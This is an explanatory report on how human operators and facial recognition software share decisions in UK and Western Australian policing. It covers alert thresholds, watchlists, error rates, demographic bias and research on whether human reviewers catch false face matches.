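# How Human Operators and AI Share Decisions in Security and Policing, and Who Is Responsible

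## What do the operator and the machine each do?

Police forces, airports, schools and shops use software that compares faces, analyzes video, listens for gunshots, inspects bags and scores people for risk. Usually the software produces an output, such as a possible face match, and a person decides what to do about it. That person's job is called human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The person monitors the system's output and intervenes when something looks wrong.

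The division of work between people and software is easiest to see in live facial recognition, because British police forces have written it down in detail. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of faces of people the police are looking for. In *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*, Fussey and Murray trace British use to a trial in east London in the late 1990s, which failed because the technology was too poor. London's main police force ran ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019 and began regular use in early 2020. By December 2025, at least 13 forces in England and Wales had tried the technology, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

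### One alert, from the camera to the street

Suppose a man walks into a London railway station where police have set up a live facial recognition camera. Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), people have already made several decisions before he arrives. An officer of at least superintendent rank (an inspector, if the matter is urgent) has authorised the deployment. The police have drawn up a watchlist, typically of several hundred to a few thousand faces, and chosen where to put the camera. They have also set the threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match.

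First the camera has to capture his face within the "zone of recognition", an area smaller than the camera's full view. The software typically needs between 20 and 100 pixels between the centres of his eyes, and an ordinary two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people walking side by side. If a taller person blocks his face, or the crowd is so thick that the software skips frames to keep up, the process ends here and nobody finds out. Nobody makes a decision at this stage, and the result depends mostly on the earlier choice of where to put the camera.

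If the picture is good enough, the software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), a common vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, every algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes algorithm must generate all its templates again. The software compares the man's template with each one on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair.

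Such a score is not a probability. Different algorithms use fundamentally different scales. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this when they compared four commercial products in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), which cover immigration enforcement at UK ports, require a minimum threshold above 0.64, but a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person.

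The software raises an alert if any score passes the threshold, and otherwise deletes the man's template at once. It applies the rule, but people chose the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more matches and more mistakes, while raising it lets more wanted people walk past.

After the software issues an alert, people decide case by case. The alert shows the operator a picture from the camera and one from the watchlist. The operator, who has taken a compulsory course from the software's supplier, judges whether they show the same person, and must allow for dim light, a head covering or a downward glance that might have caused a false match. The operator and the engagement officer, the police officer who may walk up to the man, are both reviewers, meaning people who judge whether an output is correct before anybody acts on it.

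The British Transport Police policy is slightly inconsistent about who makes the final decision. Its overview of the process leaves the decision to the operator "or" the engagement officer, but its description of the roles leaves the final decision to the engagement officer. The Home Office says more directly that the operator may favour a stop, but the engagement officer must always make the final decision, because that officer needs to understand the legal basis for his or her actions.

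The chain is longer at the ports. A police officer reviews the alert first and, if the pictures seem to match, refers it to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If the immigration officer agrees, a description goes to a colleague, who approaches the passenger and establishes their identity, nationality and status. The immigration officer sees only pairs that the police officer has already accepted, so the two reviews are not independent checks.

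At the station, all this has to happen before the man walks out of reach. If the review supports a stop, British Transport Police generally expect officers to make one, though an alert must never lead to one automatically. Fussey and Murray, who observed the last six London test deployments from beginning to end, list a "presumption to intervene" among the weaknesses of human oversight there. An alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or a detention, so the officer should make further checks first. The only exception is when the man refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that waiting is impossible. The officer may then use those powers and check as soon as possible afterwards.

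The engagement officer then tells the operator what happened, and the operator logs it. A central register counts the true and false alerts, with the apparent age, sex and race of the people involved. The police delete the biometric data within 24 hours unless they need it for an investigation or a complaint. They delete ordinary camera footage within 31 days. After that, anyone assessing the operator's judgment will usually have only the log as evidence.

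The operator does not have to be near the person on camera. In the London trials, the control centre was usually in a van close by. Computer Weekly reported in June 2026 that London police would put cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Officers would monitor the cameras remotely and run them only while other officers were at the location.

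### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the tasks people do with automated systems into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Live facial recognition automates the first two almost completely, while people make the final choice and act on it. Edakoth and colleagues describe a finer scheme for biometric systems, with separate levels of automation for capturing data, processing the signal, storing data, comparing and deciding.

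In this framework, a human decides at the third stage, but only about the few faces that passed the second, so "a human decides" is an incomplete description. Edakoth and colleagues call this arrangement sequential, because the reviewer cannot start until the algorithm has finished. In a pooled arrangement, the person and the algorithm judge the same faces separately, and someone combines the results. Almost everything in the table below is sequential, though details vary by site.

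| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition | Camera | Software scores each face and raises alerts | Operator, then engagement officer | Engagement officer |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Investigator supplies a picture | Software ranks similar faces | Trained user, then investigating officer | Investigating officer |
| Video analytics | Cameras already on site | Software flags a set pattern, such as a person climbing a fence | Control-room operator | Guard or patrol |
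| Weapon detection | Camera or walk-through scanner | Software marks a suspicious object or part of the body | Guard | Guard |
| Gunshot detection | Microphones | Software classifies a bang and estimates its location | Reviewer who listens to the recording, then dispatcher | Patrol officers |
| Baggage screening | X-ray or CT scanner | Software outlines possible threats | Screener | Officer who opens the bag |
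| Risk scores | Existing records | Software calculates a score | Officer or other official | The same person or a colleague |

Retrospective facial recognition searches a gallery, a stored collection such as custody photographs, for an unknown person in a picture taken earlier. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS RFR Policy Document* divides a search into nine stages, with the human steps at different points from those in a live alert. A user submits the picture and, if it contains several faces, picks which to search for. The software then makes the template, compares it with the gallery and returns possible matches in order of similarity. The user decides whether any of them is viable and whether to send it to the investigating officer. The user therefore has to decide which of several candidates, if any, is the person, whereas a live operator decides whether a single pair of faces matches while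 a crowd moves past. In a third variant, which police call operator-initiated, an officer photographs someone with a phone to find out who they are.

The systems also differ in what the reviewer can check. The reviewer can look at a face, a bag or a video clip on the screen and form a view. For a gunshot, the evidence is a second or two of sound. A risk score is a prediction, so the official cannot see whether it is right and can only ask whether the records behind it are accurate and whether they leave out something important.

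### Approving, supervising and reviewing in bulk

The word "oversight" covers at least three different jobs. In the first, an operator checks each alert, and nothing happens unless she approves it. In the second, the system carries on unless a supervisor intervenes to stop it. The third is bulk review, in which someone later goes through many results together to look for patterns that no single case would show.

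A single police deployment can contain all three kinds of oversight. The operator approves alerts one by one. A tactical commander supervises the whole deployment and can suspend or end it. Within 31 days the force holds a debrief, where it might notice that false alerts fall mostly on one ethnic group. Gaube and colleagues instead group approving and supervising as "real-time" oversight. They add a "systemic" layer, whose members retrain or redesign the system, and a "compliance" layer, whose members enforce regulations and contracts.

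People do not necessarily check well when they must approve every output, although this sounds like the safest arrangement. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Exam marking differs greatly from policing, and these were design workshops rather than an experiment on accuracy, but people reviewing a queue of alerts also have limited time for each one.

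Faas and colleagues also adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from an earlier paper by Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough to spot a problem, be in command of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. The facial recognition operator clearly meets the first condition, since she can dismiss an alert. It is much less clear whether two photographs and a supplier's course are enough for her to meet the second.

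### Errors and how to measure them

A false positive is a wrong alert or match, such as when the software links the man at the station to a stranger on the watchlist. A false negative is a real target that the system or the person misses. In a sequential arrangement, the reviewer can remove the software's false positives but cannot correct its false negatives, because those faces never reach the screen. The reviewer can also add false negatives by dismissing correct alerts.

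How likely an alert is to be correct depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the system checks. The College of Policing illustrates its accuracy measures with a system that catches nine in ten of the watchlisted people who pass and raises a false alert for one in every thousand passers-by. If 10,000 people walk past and ten are on the watchlist, the system raises nine correct alerts and about ten false ones. If only one is on the watchlist, it still raises about ten false alerts but at most one correct one, so nearly every alert is wrong even though the software is just as accurate.

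British Transport Police measure the false alert rate before and after the operator's review. If ten false alerts give a rate of 0.1% and the operator dismisses six of them, the rate drops to 0.04%. This drop shows what the review contributes only if the operator is right. Under the College of Policing definitions, an alert counts as false when the operator judges that the pictures show different people, even if no one has spoken to the person concerned. A false alert is "confirmed" only through a conversation in the street. A true match that the operator wrongly dismisses is therefore counted as the machine's error. Fussey and Murray warn against this confusion, because a human can reject an alert whether or not the software was right.

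The opposite error is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias accepts a match between two rather different faces because the software proposed it.

To measure reviewers properly, researchers need pairs of faces for which they know the answer. They then count two things. The hit rate is the share of genuine matches that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong matches that the reviewer accepts. Signal detection theory, which Edakoth and colleagues apply to face matching, turns these into two separate measures:

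d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, one of 0.84 gives about 1, and one of 0.16 gives about −1. The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, or how well the reviewer tells genuine matches from wrong ones. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much evidence the reviewer demands before saying yes. If c is zero, the reviewer leans neither way, and if it is negative, the reviewer leans towards yes.

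Anna, an invented reviewer, accepts 84% of genuine matches and 16% of wrong ones, so her d′ is about 2 and her c is about 0. Ben, also invented, accepts 93% of genuine matches and 31% of wrong ones, so his d′ is also about 2, but his c is about −0.5. Ben accepts more genuine matches because he says yes more readily, not because he is better at comparing faces.

If Anna and Ben each review 110 alerts, of which ten are genuine, Anna passes on about eight genuine alerts and 16 false ones, while Ben passes on about nine and 31. Ben finds about one more wanted person but sends officers after about 15 more people who were wrongly matched. A police force might accept that when hunting a bomber, but probably should not when looking for people who skipped a court date. Sensitivity and criterion also help to diagnose automation bias. If Anna grew so used to the software that she began accepting its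 matches too readily, her criterion would fall but her sensitivity might not change, and training in comparing faces might then do little to help her.

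## Who decides which alerts the operator sees?

The software also has a criterion, a threshold that works much like Anna's or Ben's readiness to say yes, except that somebody else sets it, usually long before the operator starts work. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 London deployments between 6 January and 16 October, all with a threshold of 0.64. In Western Australia, where police tried live facial recognition for five months in 2026, an officer of at least superintendent rank endorsed each deployment after considering the location and the kinds of people on the watchlist. The supplier had already built the algorithm and fixed the scale on which it scores faces.

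### Choosing a threshold

Face recognition software usually gives a higher score to two pictures of the same person than to pictures of two different people, but the scores overlap. A wanted man filmed from above in bad light may score lower against his own custody photograph than a stranger who looks like him. No alert threshold sorts such cases correctly, so whoever sets it has to decide whether to miss more wanted people or flag more strangers.

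In a hypothetical case, 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. At a low threshold, the software might find 19 of the 20 and raise 50 false alerts. At a medium threshold, it might find 17 and raise five false alerts, and at a high threshold, it might find 12 and raise none. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds two more wanted people and wrongly flags 45 more people. Whether that is justified depends on who the two wanted people are.

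Rob Watts, the president of the supplier Corsight AI, makes the same point in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. A shopping mall with 40 million visitors a year wants only near-certain alerts, because its guards could not deal with the rest. Police chasing an armed murderer would want to look at any relevant footage, even if the algorithm were "only 90 percent sure". (The percentage is loose talk, since a similarity score is not a probability.)

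Blur or a bad angle lowers the match score between two pictures of the same person, so a threshold that works well on clear pictures misses more people on poor ones. A manager can lower the threshold to catch some of them, but this also produces more false alerts. Only better pictures or a better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Choosing the watchlist and the place

The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so a longer list creates more chances for a mistake. As a rough rule:

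expected false alerts ≈ N × W × p

Here N is the number of faces scanned, W is the number of faces on the watchlist, and p is the chance that two different people score above the threshold. If a force doubles its watchlist and changes nothing else, it should expect about twice as many false alerts. London's watchlists in 2026 held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 faces. Western Australia's held around 4,000, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

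The kinds of people on the list matter as much as its length. Western Australia's police included people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences, people under legal restrictions, missing people and people who might be a danger to themselves or others. Half of the trial's 292 alerts led officers to speak to registered sex offenders. Much of the system's use was therefore monitoring, though most people probably imagine it as a way to catch fugitives. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British campaign group, similarly disputes that police in London mainly use the cameras to find serious wanted criminals.

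The choice of location can greatly change how many alerts the operator sees. On 5 March 2026, London police scanned about 12,200 faces outside Richmond station, which produced three alerts and no arrests. On 16 April they scanned about 12,500 on North End in Croydon, which produced 18 alerts and nine arrests. The threshold was the same and the watchlists were nearly the same length. Police went back to North End 30 times during the period the log covers. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* attributes the choice of Croydon for fixed cameras to high crime and earlier deployments there.

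This is a sensible reason, but it means that even software that never made a mistake would flag more people from the neighbourhoods where police chose to put it. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the system disproportionately flags Black Londoners. A low error rate does not refute that objection, because correct alerts can also be disproportionate.

### One wrong alert in 150,000 faces, or one in 32 alerts

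The error rate of live facial recognition depends heavily on whether police divide the incorrect alerts by the number of faces scanned or by the total number of alerts. Western Australia's trial ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. According to the police force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and generated 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force divided the nine errors by the number of faces and published an error rate of 0.00065%. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%.

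The two rates were just as far apart partway through the trial. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported that after three months the force had counted 905,117 faces, 209 alerts and eight wrong alerts. The wrong alerts were about 0.0009% of faces but 3.8% of alerts. Only one of the next 83 alerts was wrong, which lowered both rates, but with so few errors, chance alone could easily explain the improvement.

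Both rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. A pedestrian wants to know how likely the software is to mistake her for somebody on the list, which is about one in 150,000. That rate is of almost no use to the operator, because he never sees the 1.38 million faces that didn't trigger an alert. He needs to know how likely the alert on his screen is to be wrong, and the chance of that is about one in 32.

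The two rates come apart because targets are rare, as in the College of Policing's example. Let b be the base rate, H the chance that the software raises an alert for somebody on the watchlist, and F the chance that it raises a false alert for anybody else. Then:

share of alerts that are wrong = F(1 − b) ÷ [F(1 − b) + Hb]

In Western Australia the software raised nine wrong alerts and 283 correct ones, or about one correct alert for every 4,900 faces. If people on the list had been a tenth as common and the software equally accurate, it would have raised about 28 correct alerts and the same nine wrong ones, so about a quarter of the alerts would have been wrong.

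British Transport Police had an extreme example of this. Between February and July 2026, they scanned more than 500,000 faces in 18 deployments at London railway stations. The software raised one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The error rate per face scanned was lower than Western Australia's, but the error rate per alert was 100%. One alert is too small a sample to give that percentage much weight.

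| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False, per face | False, per alert | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June–October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% | 122 |
| London, January–October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,880 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | about 1,500 |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% | 0 |
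| Essex, October 2023–February 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% | 11 |

Overall accuracy is an even less informative measure. Essex's results work out at 99.9997% accuracy, but a camera that was switched off would have scored about 99.98%. It would have been wrong only about the people it should have flagged, of whom the real system correctly flagged 60.

Neither the rate per face nor the rate per alert covers false negatives. If a wanted man walks past and the software scores him just below the threshold, nobody records the miss. The rates also don't show whether a person belonged on the watchlist or whether police treated people properly after an alert.

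Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia says the real error rate will be known only once the cases of the 122 people arrested have gone through court, and that it will be 50% if half escape conviction, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). This seems to be the wrong way to measure face matching, because a court can acquit someone the camera identified correctly, but it is a fair warning against treating arrests as proof of success. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre questions whether scanning more than a million people is proportionate at all, which no error rate could settle.

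The police commissioner, Col Blanch, replied that the nine wrong alerts led to no arrests. Each one ended in a conversation, which means that all nine got past the officers who were supposed to check them first.

### London and South Wales

The London figures in the table are sums of the individual entries in the Metropolitan Police log. As far as police can tell, the system rarely picks out the wrong person. A correct alert does not always lead to action. At the first deployment of the year, in Ilford, all 12 alerts were correct. Officers made seven arrests, dealt with two people in some other way and took no action over three.

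All 17 false alerts in the log are in the "confirmed" column, and the "unconfirmed" column is zero throughout. Under the College of Policing definitions, this means police discovered every recorded false alert by talking to the person. Either London's operators never rejected an alert from the pictures alone, or nobody logged it when they did. About a dozen alerts are not marked as true or false. The number of faces is an estimate, and public statements about 2025 range from "more than three million" faces to 4.2 million.

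London's false alert rate per face is lower than Western Australia's, even though its watchlist is more than four times as long. A stricter threshold might explain this, but so might better pictures or a different version of the software. Western Australia's police call their threshold "conservative" but give no number on their public page.

South Wales Police have a cleaner record but far fewer arrests. By August 2025 they had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without a false alert, according to Wales 247. Peskett, reporting police data for the news site Nation.Cymru, counted 93 arrests from more than 150 deployments since 2017, and hundreds of mistaken interventions in the first few years. That is less than one arrest per deployment, compared with about five in London in 2026, though the comparison is rough because the crowds and watchlists differ. A cautious threshold would produce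 this pattern of few mistakes and few finds, and counting only false alerts would make it look like a success.

Live facial recognition has improved since its early years. In 2017, London police got 96 alerts at the Notting Hill Carnival, a huge annual street festival, and 95 were false. In 2025, 96 of 98 were correct, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*. The London log lists 221 alerts at four locations in the area over the Carnival weekend of 2026, one of them false. Better algorithms probably account for much of this improvement, but the counts don't show how much is due to different thresholds and watchlists.

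### Errors by ethnicity

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, has tested several of the algorithms that British police use, including facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, which it evaluated for the London and South Wales forces (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). It found no statistically significant difference in performance between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, Computer Weekly reported. Tony Mansfield, a principal scientist at the laboratory, told members of Parliament that at lower thresholds the system "starts showing a bias against Black males and females combined", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. He said he did not believe police used such settings.

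This gives London police a good reason for choosing 0.64. It also shows how a manager can change the amount of bias by moving the threshold, without changing the algorithm. Suppose pictures of two different Black people tend to score slightly higher than pictures of two different white people. Many more of the Black pairs will pass a low threshold, but hardly any pairs will pass a high one, so fewer people are affected. However, a test that produces very few errors cannot distinguish a small bias from chance, so finding "no statistically significant difference" does not prove that there is no difference.

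Between September 2024 and September 2025, police in London made 962 arrests using facial recognition and recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces. Eight of the ten involved Black people. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

How surprising eight out of ten is depends on what share of the passers-by were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 18; if a third were, about one time in 300. The force's reply is therefore convincing only if Black people made up a large share of the crowd, or if the force used some other comparison. That share is hard to establish because the software deletes the data of everyone who raises no alert. The watchlist could also matter, because if it contains many Black faces,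 the software compares each Black passer-by with more people who look somewhat like them.

### The Police National Database

For retrospective searches, forces across the United Kingdom use a Cognitec algorithm that the Home Office bought. They search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month. The National Physical Laboratory also tested this algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), at the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person was in the gallery. It was also more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

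The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who is not in the gallery still returns a match. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, says that analysts measured these rates at "a lower setting". It is unclear how close that setting was to everyday police use, because the Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell journalists the current threshold.

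*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents to trace how police settled on the lower threshold. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

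The forces had reason to object to the higher threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, it would reduce the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to about 3,500. The laboratory's error rates, which reached 5.5% for Black people overall, are far too small to explain this fall of 42 percentage points across all searches. If those rates held in daily use, the higher threshold must have hidden many correct matches. But the rates may have been higher in daily use, since a bigger gallery and poorer pictures both produce more errors. To know what it was giving up by keeping the higher threshold, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct, which a simple count does not show.

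Critics think the decision was wrong anyway. Pete Fussey, who observed the London trials, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Two elected police and crime commissioners concluded, in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that her office had only just heard about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

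Police accept a high threshold on the street but rejected one for the database, probably because different mistakes are visible in each place. On the street, a false alert leads to an awkward conversation and an entry in a public log, while a wanted man whom the software misses walks on unnoticed. In a database search, the investigator notices immediately if nothing comes up, but a stranger whose photograph wrongly appears in the results may never find out.

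The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, which it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. It originally planned operational tests for early 2026. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that by November 2026 the department was promising to make the algorithm available to police in 2027. It was also promising a law requiring forces to show independent evidence that their systems are not biased. The Home Office's main defence of the existing system is that a trained user and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match before police act on it.

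## Can a reviewer catch a false face match?

The Home Office's defence works only if people can tell two strangers apart in photographs. Most people find this surprisingly hard, even in the simplest version of the task. Psychologists usually test people with that version, in which someone looks at one pair of faces and chooses between "same person" and "different people".

### Comparing two strangers

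People are very good at recognising faces they know but much worse with strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate for strangers' faces at 10–20% when the pictures are good, and above 30% when they vary as much as everyday pictures do. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

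Professional experience doesn't reliably make people better at matching faces. Carragher and Hancock cite a test in which officers who issue passports did no better on average than untrained people, though individual officers got between 57% and 95% of pairs right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) lists notaries and supermarket cashiers among the other groups that did no better than novices. German passport officers did beat novices in one test, but they tended to do worse the longer they had been in the job, so their initial training may explain their advantage. Forensic facial examiners, who compare features one by one, do reliably better than most people, and so do "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural ability.

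A police force that chooses an operator without testing her therefore doesn't know whether her score is closer to 57% or 95%, and she probably doesn't know either. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, asked 160 people how confident they were in their ability to match faces, and found no significant relationship between their confidence and their scores.

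### False matches from commercial software

A police reviewer has a harder job than people who take these standard tests, because the software has already discarded nearly all the pairs that look different. To find out how people cope with the remaining pairs, Edakoth and colleagues ran 2,290 good photographs of 2,087 people through four commercial algorithms, which made about nine million comparisons in all.

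For each algorithm, the researchers calculated the thresholds that would produce false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly reports as matches. The researchers chose the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each of the three bands of similarity scores between these thresholds. They added the three genuine matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold.

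Each of the 801 volunteers then judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of which showed different people. The volunteers had no training in comparing faces and didn't know what the algorithm had decided. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The volunteers had no time limit, but most finished within ten minutes.

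| Band, by false match rate | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Untrained people therefore caught most of the false matches, even in the strictest band. Detection fell from 91.5% to 79% there, so the share of false matches that people missed more than doubled. The paper's discussion mistakenly states that detection rates themselves "dropped by more than half".

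The volunteers did worse on genuine matches, recognising only 67% of them. If police reviewers did the same, they would reject about a third of correct alerts. Real reviewers would probably do better, because the researchers had picked the genuine pairs that the software rated least alike and counted every "not sure" as a rejection. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, so the volunteers may also have got into the habit of answering "different".

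Edakoth and colleagues also report that people leaned less towards "different" in the strictest band, based on a fall in the criterion (c) from 0.46 to 0.18. But the volunteers saw all the pairs mixed together and could not know which band a pair came from. The criterion fell because the researchers used the same genuine matches, and so the same 67% hit rate, for all three bands. With the hit rate fixed, any rise in false alarms must lower c by half as much as it lowers d′, which matches the reported falls of 0.28 and 0.57. The simplest explanation is that the faces in the strictest band were harder to tell apart.

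These face pairs were harder to match than pairs that people had chosen to be difficult. People's sensitivity was 1.24 on the strictest band, compared with 1.64 to 1.75 on the short versions of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2, a widely used test whose pairs experts and novices helped to select.

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each missing at most 1% of genuine matches at every threshold, but people caught some algorithms' false matches more often than others'. The published values of d′ and c imply that in the strictest band people accepted about 16% of the false matches from algorithm A, 17% from D, 24% from B and 29% from C. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors, as well as how many it makes. This is sensible, but each percentage rests on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set of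 three, so the figures are quite precise for those faces, but one pair of unusually close lookalikes could have made C's rate the highest.

### Does a stricter threshold backfire?

Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings have an unintended consequence, since the false matches that remain are harder to spot. A police force might conclude that it should loosen its threshold so that its reviewers can do their job better. This would be a serious mistake. The earlier formula for false alerts multiplied the faces scanned by the length of the watchlist and the false match rate (N × W × p). To include the reviewer, multiply by a, the share of false matches that she accepts:

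false matches that survive review ≈ N × W × p × a

Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and the software compares each of them with 100 faces on a watchlist, making a million comparisons. At a loose setting, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the software raises about 1,000 false alerts, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let through 85. At a strict setting, with a rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about ten false alerts, and reviewers who accept 21% let through about two. The strict setting leaves about one-fortieth as many errors, even though reviewers accept false alerts about two and a half times as often.

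This is an approximation because it applies the result from one band to every false match above a threshold. At the loose setting this makes little difference, because nine in ten of the false matches fall in the loosest band, and including the harder ones raises the share accepted only from 8.5% to about 8.8%. At the strict setting, a tenth of the false matches score higher than any the volunteers saw. Even if reviewers accepted all of those, they would accept 29% of the false matches overall, and the strict setting would still leave about thirty times fewer errors than the loose one.

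The calculation also assumes that people judge the thousandth alert as carefully as the twelfth, which favors the loose setting. It leaves out the extra wanted people whom a stricter threshold misses. Their number is tiny with these photographs but larger with pictures from the street.

The warning still matters because a police force can use it to judge how much to expect from the reviewer. The volunteers removed about eleven in twelve errors at the loose setting and about four in five at the strict one. The false matches that remain after a strict threshold and a human review also tend to involve people who look very alike, so the next officer who compares the two pictures may well make the same mistake.

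The 21% figure can't be used to predict results in police work. The researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band, so people should do better on typical ones, and trained examiners should do better still. But the pictures were front-facing, evenly lit and taken with the subject's cooperation. A police gallery also contains far more than 2,087 people and therefore closer lookalikes. The most important difference is probably that the volunteers didn't know what the software had decided.

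### What happens when people see the verdict

A police operator always knows that the software reported a match, because she only sees pairs it has matched. She might accept a false match because she cannot see any difference between the faces, or she might see a difference but go along with the software anyway. Better pictures would help in the first case but might do very little in the second, so it is worth trying to find out how common each one is.

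In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) put labels next to pairs of faces to imitate the screen that staff use to supervise automatic passport gates. In their first experiment, 30 students judged 210 pairs, only 15 of which showed different people. The label was right on 60% of pairs, wrong on 20% and "unresolved" on 20%. The researchers told the students that some labels were wrong and to ignore all the labels.

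The students did not reliably catch false matches. On pairs of different people, they were right 69% of the time when the label was correct, 63% when it read "unresolved" and 61% when it was wrong. On pairs showing the same person, the figures were 81%, 76% and 72%. The difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically significant, though neither differed significantly from "unresolved". The 61% is especially uncertain because each student saw only three pairs of different people with a wrong label.

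The labels may have influenced people by drawing their attention away from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann suggested. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this by measuring sensitivity and criterion separately. Looking less carefully should lower people's sensitivity, whereas deferring to the labels should change only their criterion.

The researchers recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, leaving out those who misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities. Everyone judged the same 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw no labels, and the others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, supposedly the decision of a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these people saw one label and half saw the other, so the faces could not explain any difference in answers between the two labels.

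| Label | False matches accepted | Genuine matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance, but the criterion clearly shifted between the two labels. Apparently, people could tell matching faces from different ones as well as before, but needed less evidence to answer "same" when the label was "same".

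The table also shows roughly how much each explanation matters. People accepted 25% of false matches when the label read "same person", compared with 19% in the group without labels. So about three-quarters of the mistakes would probably have happened anyway, and deference accounts for the rest. This split is imprecise because the groups were made up of different people and the margins of error for the two figures overlap slightly. It does suggest that people would still accept most of these false matches if the software's verdict were hidden, at least for faces as difficult as these.

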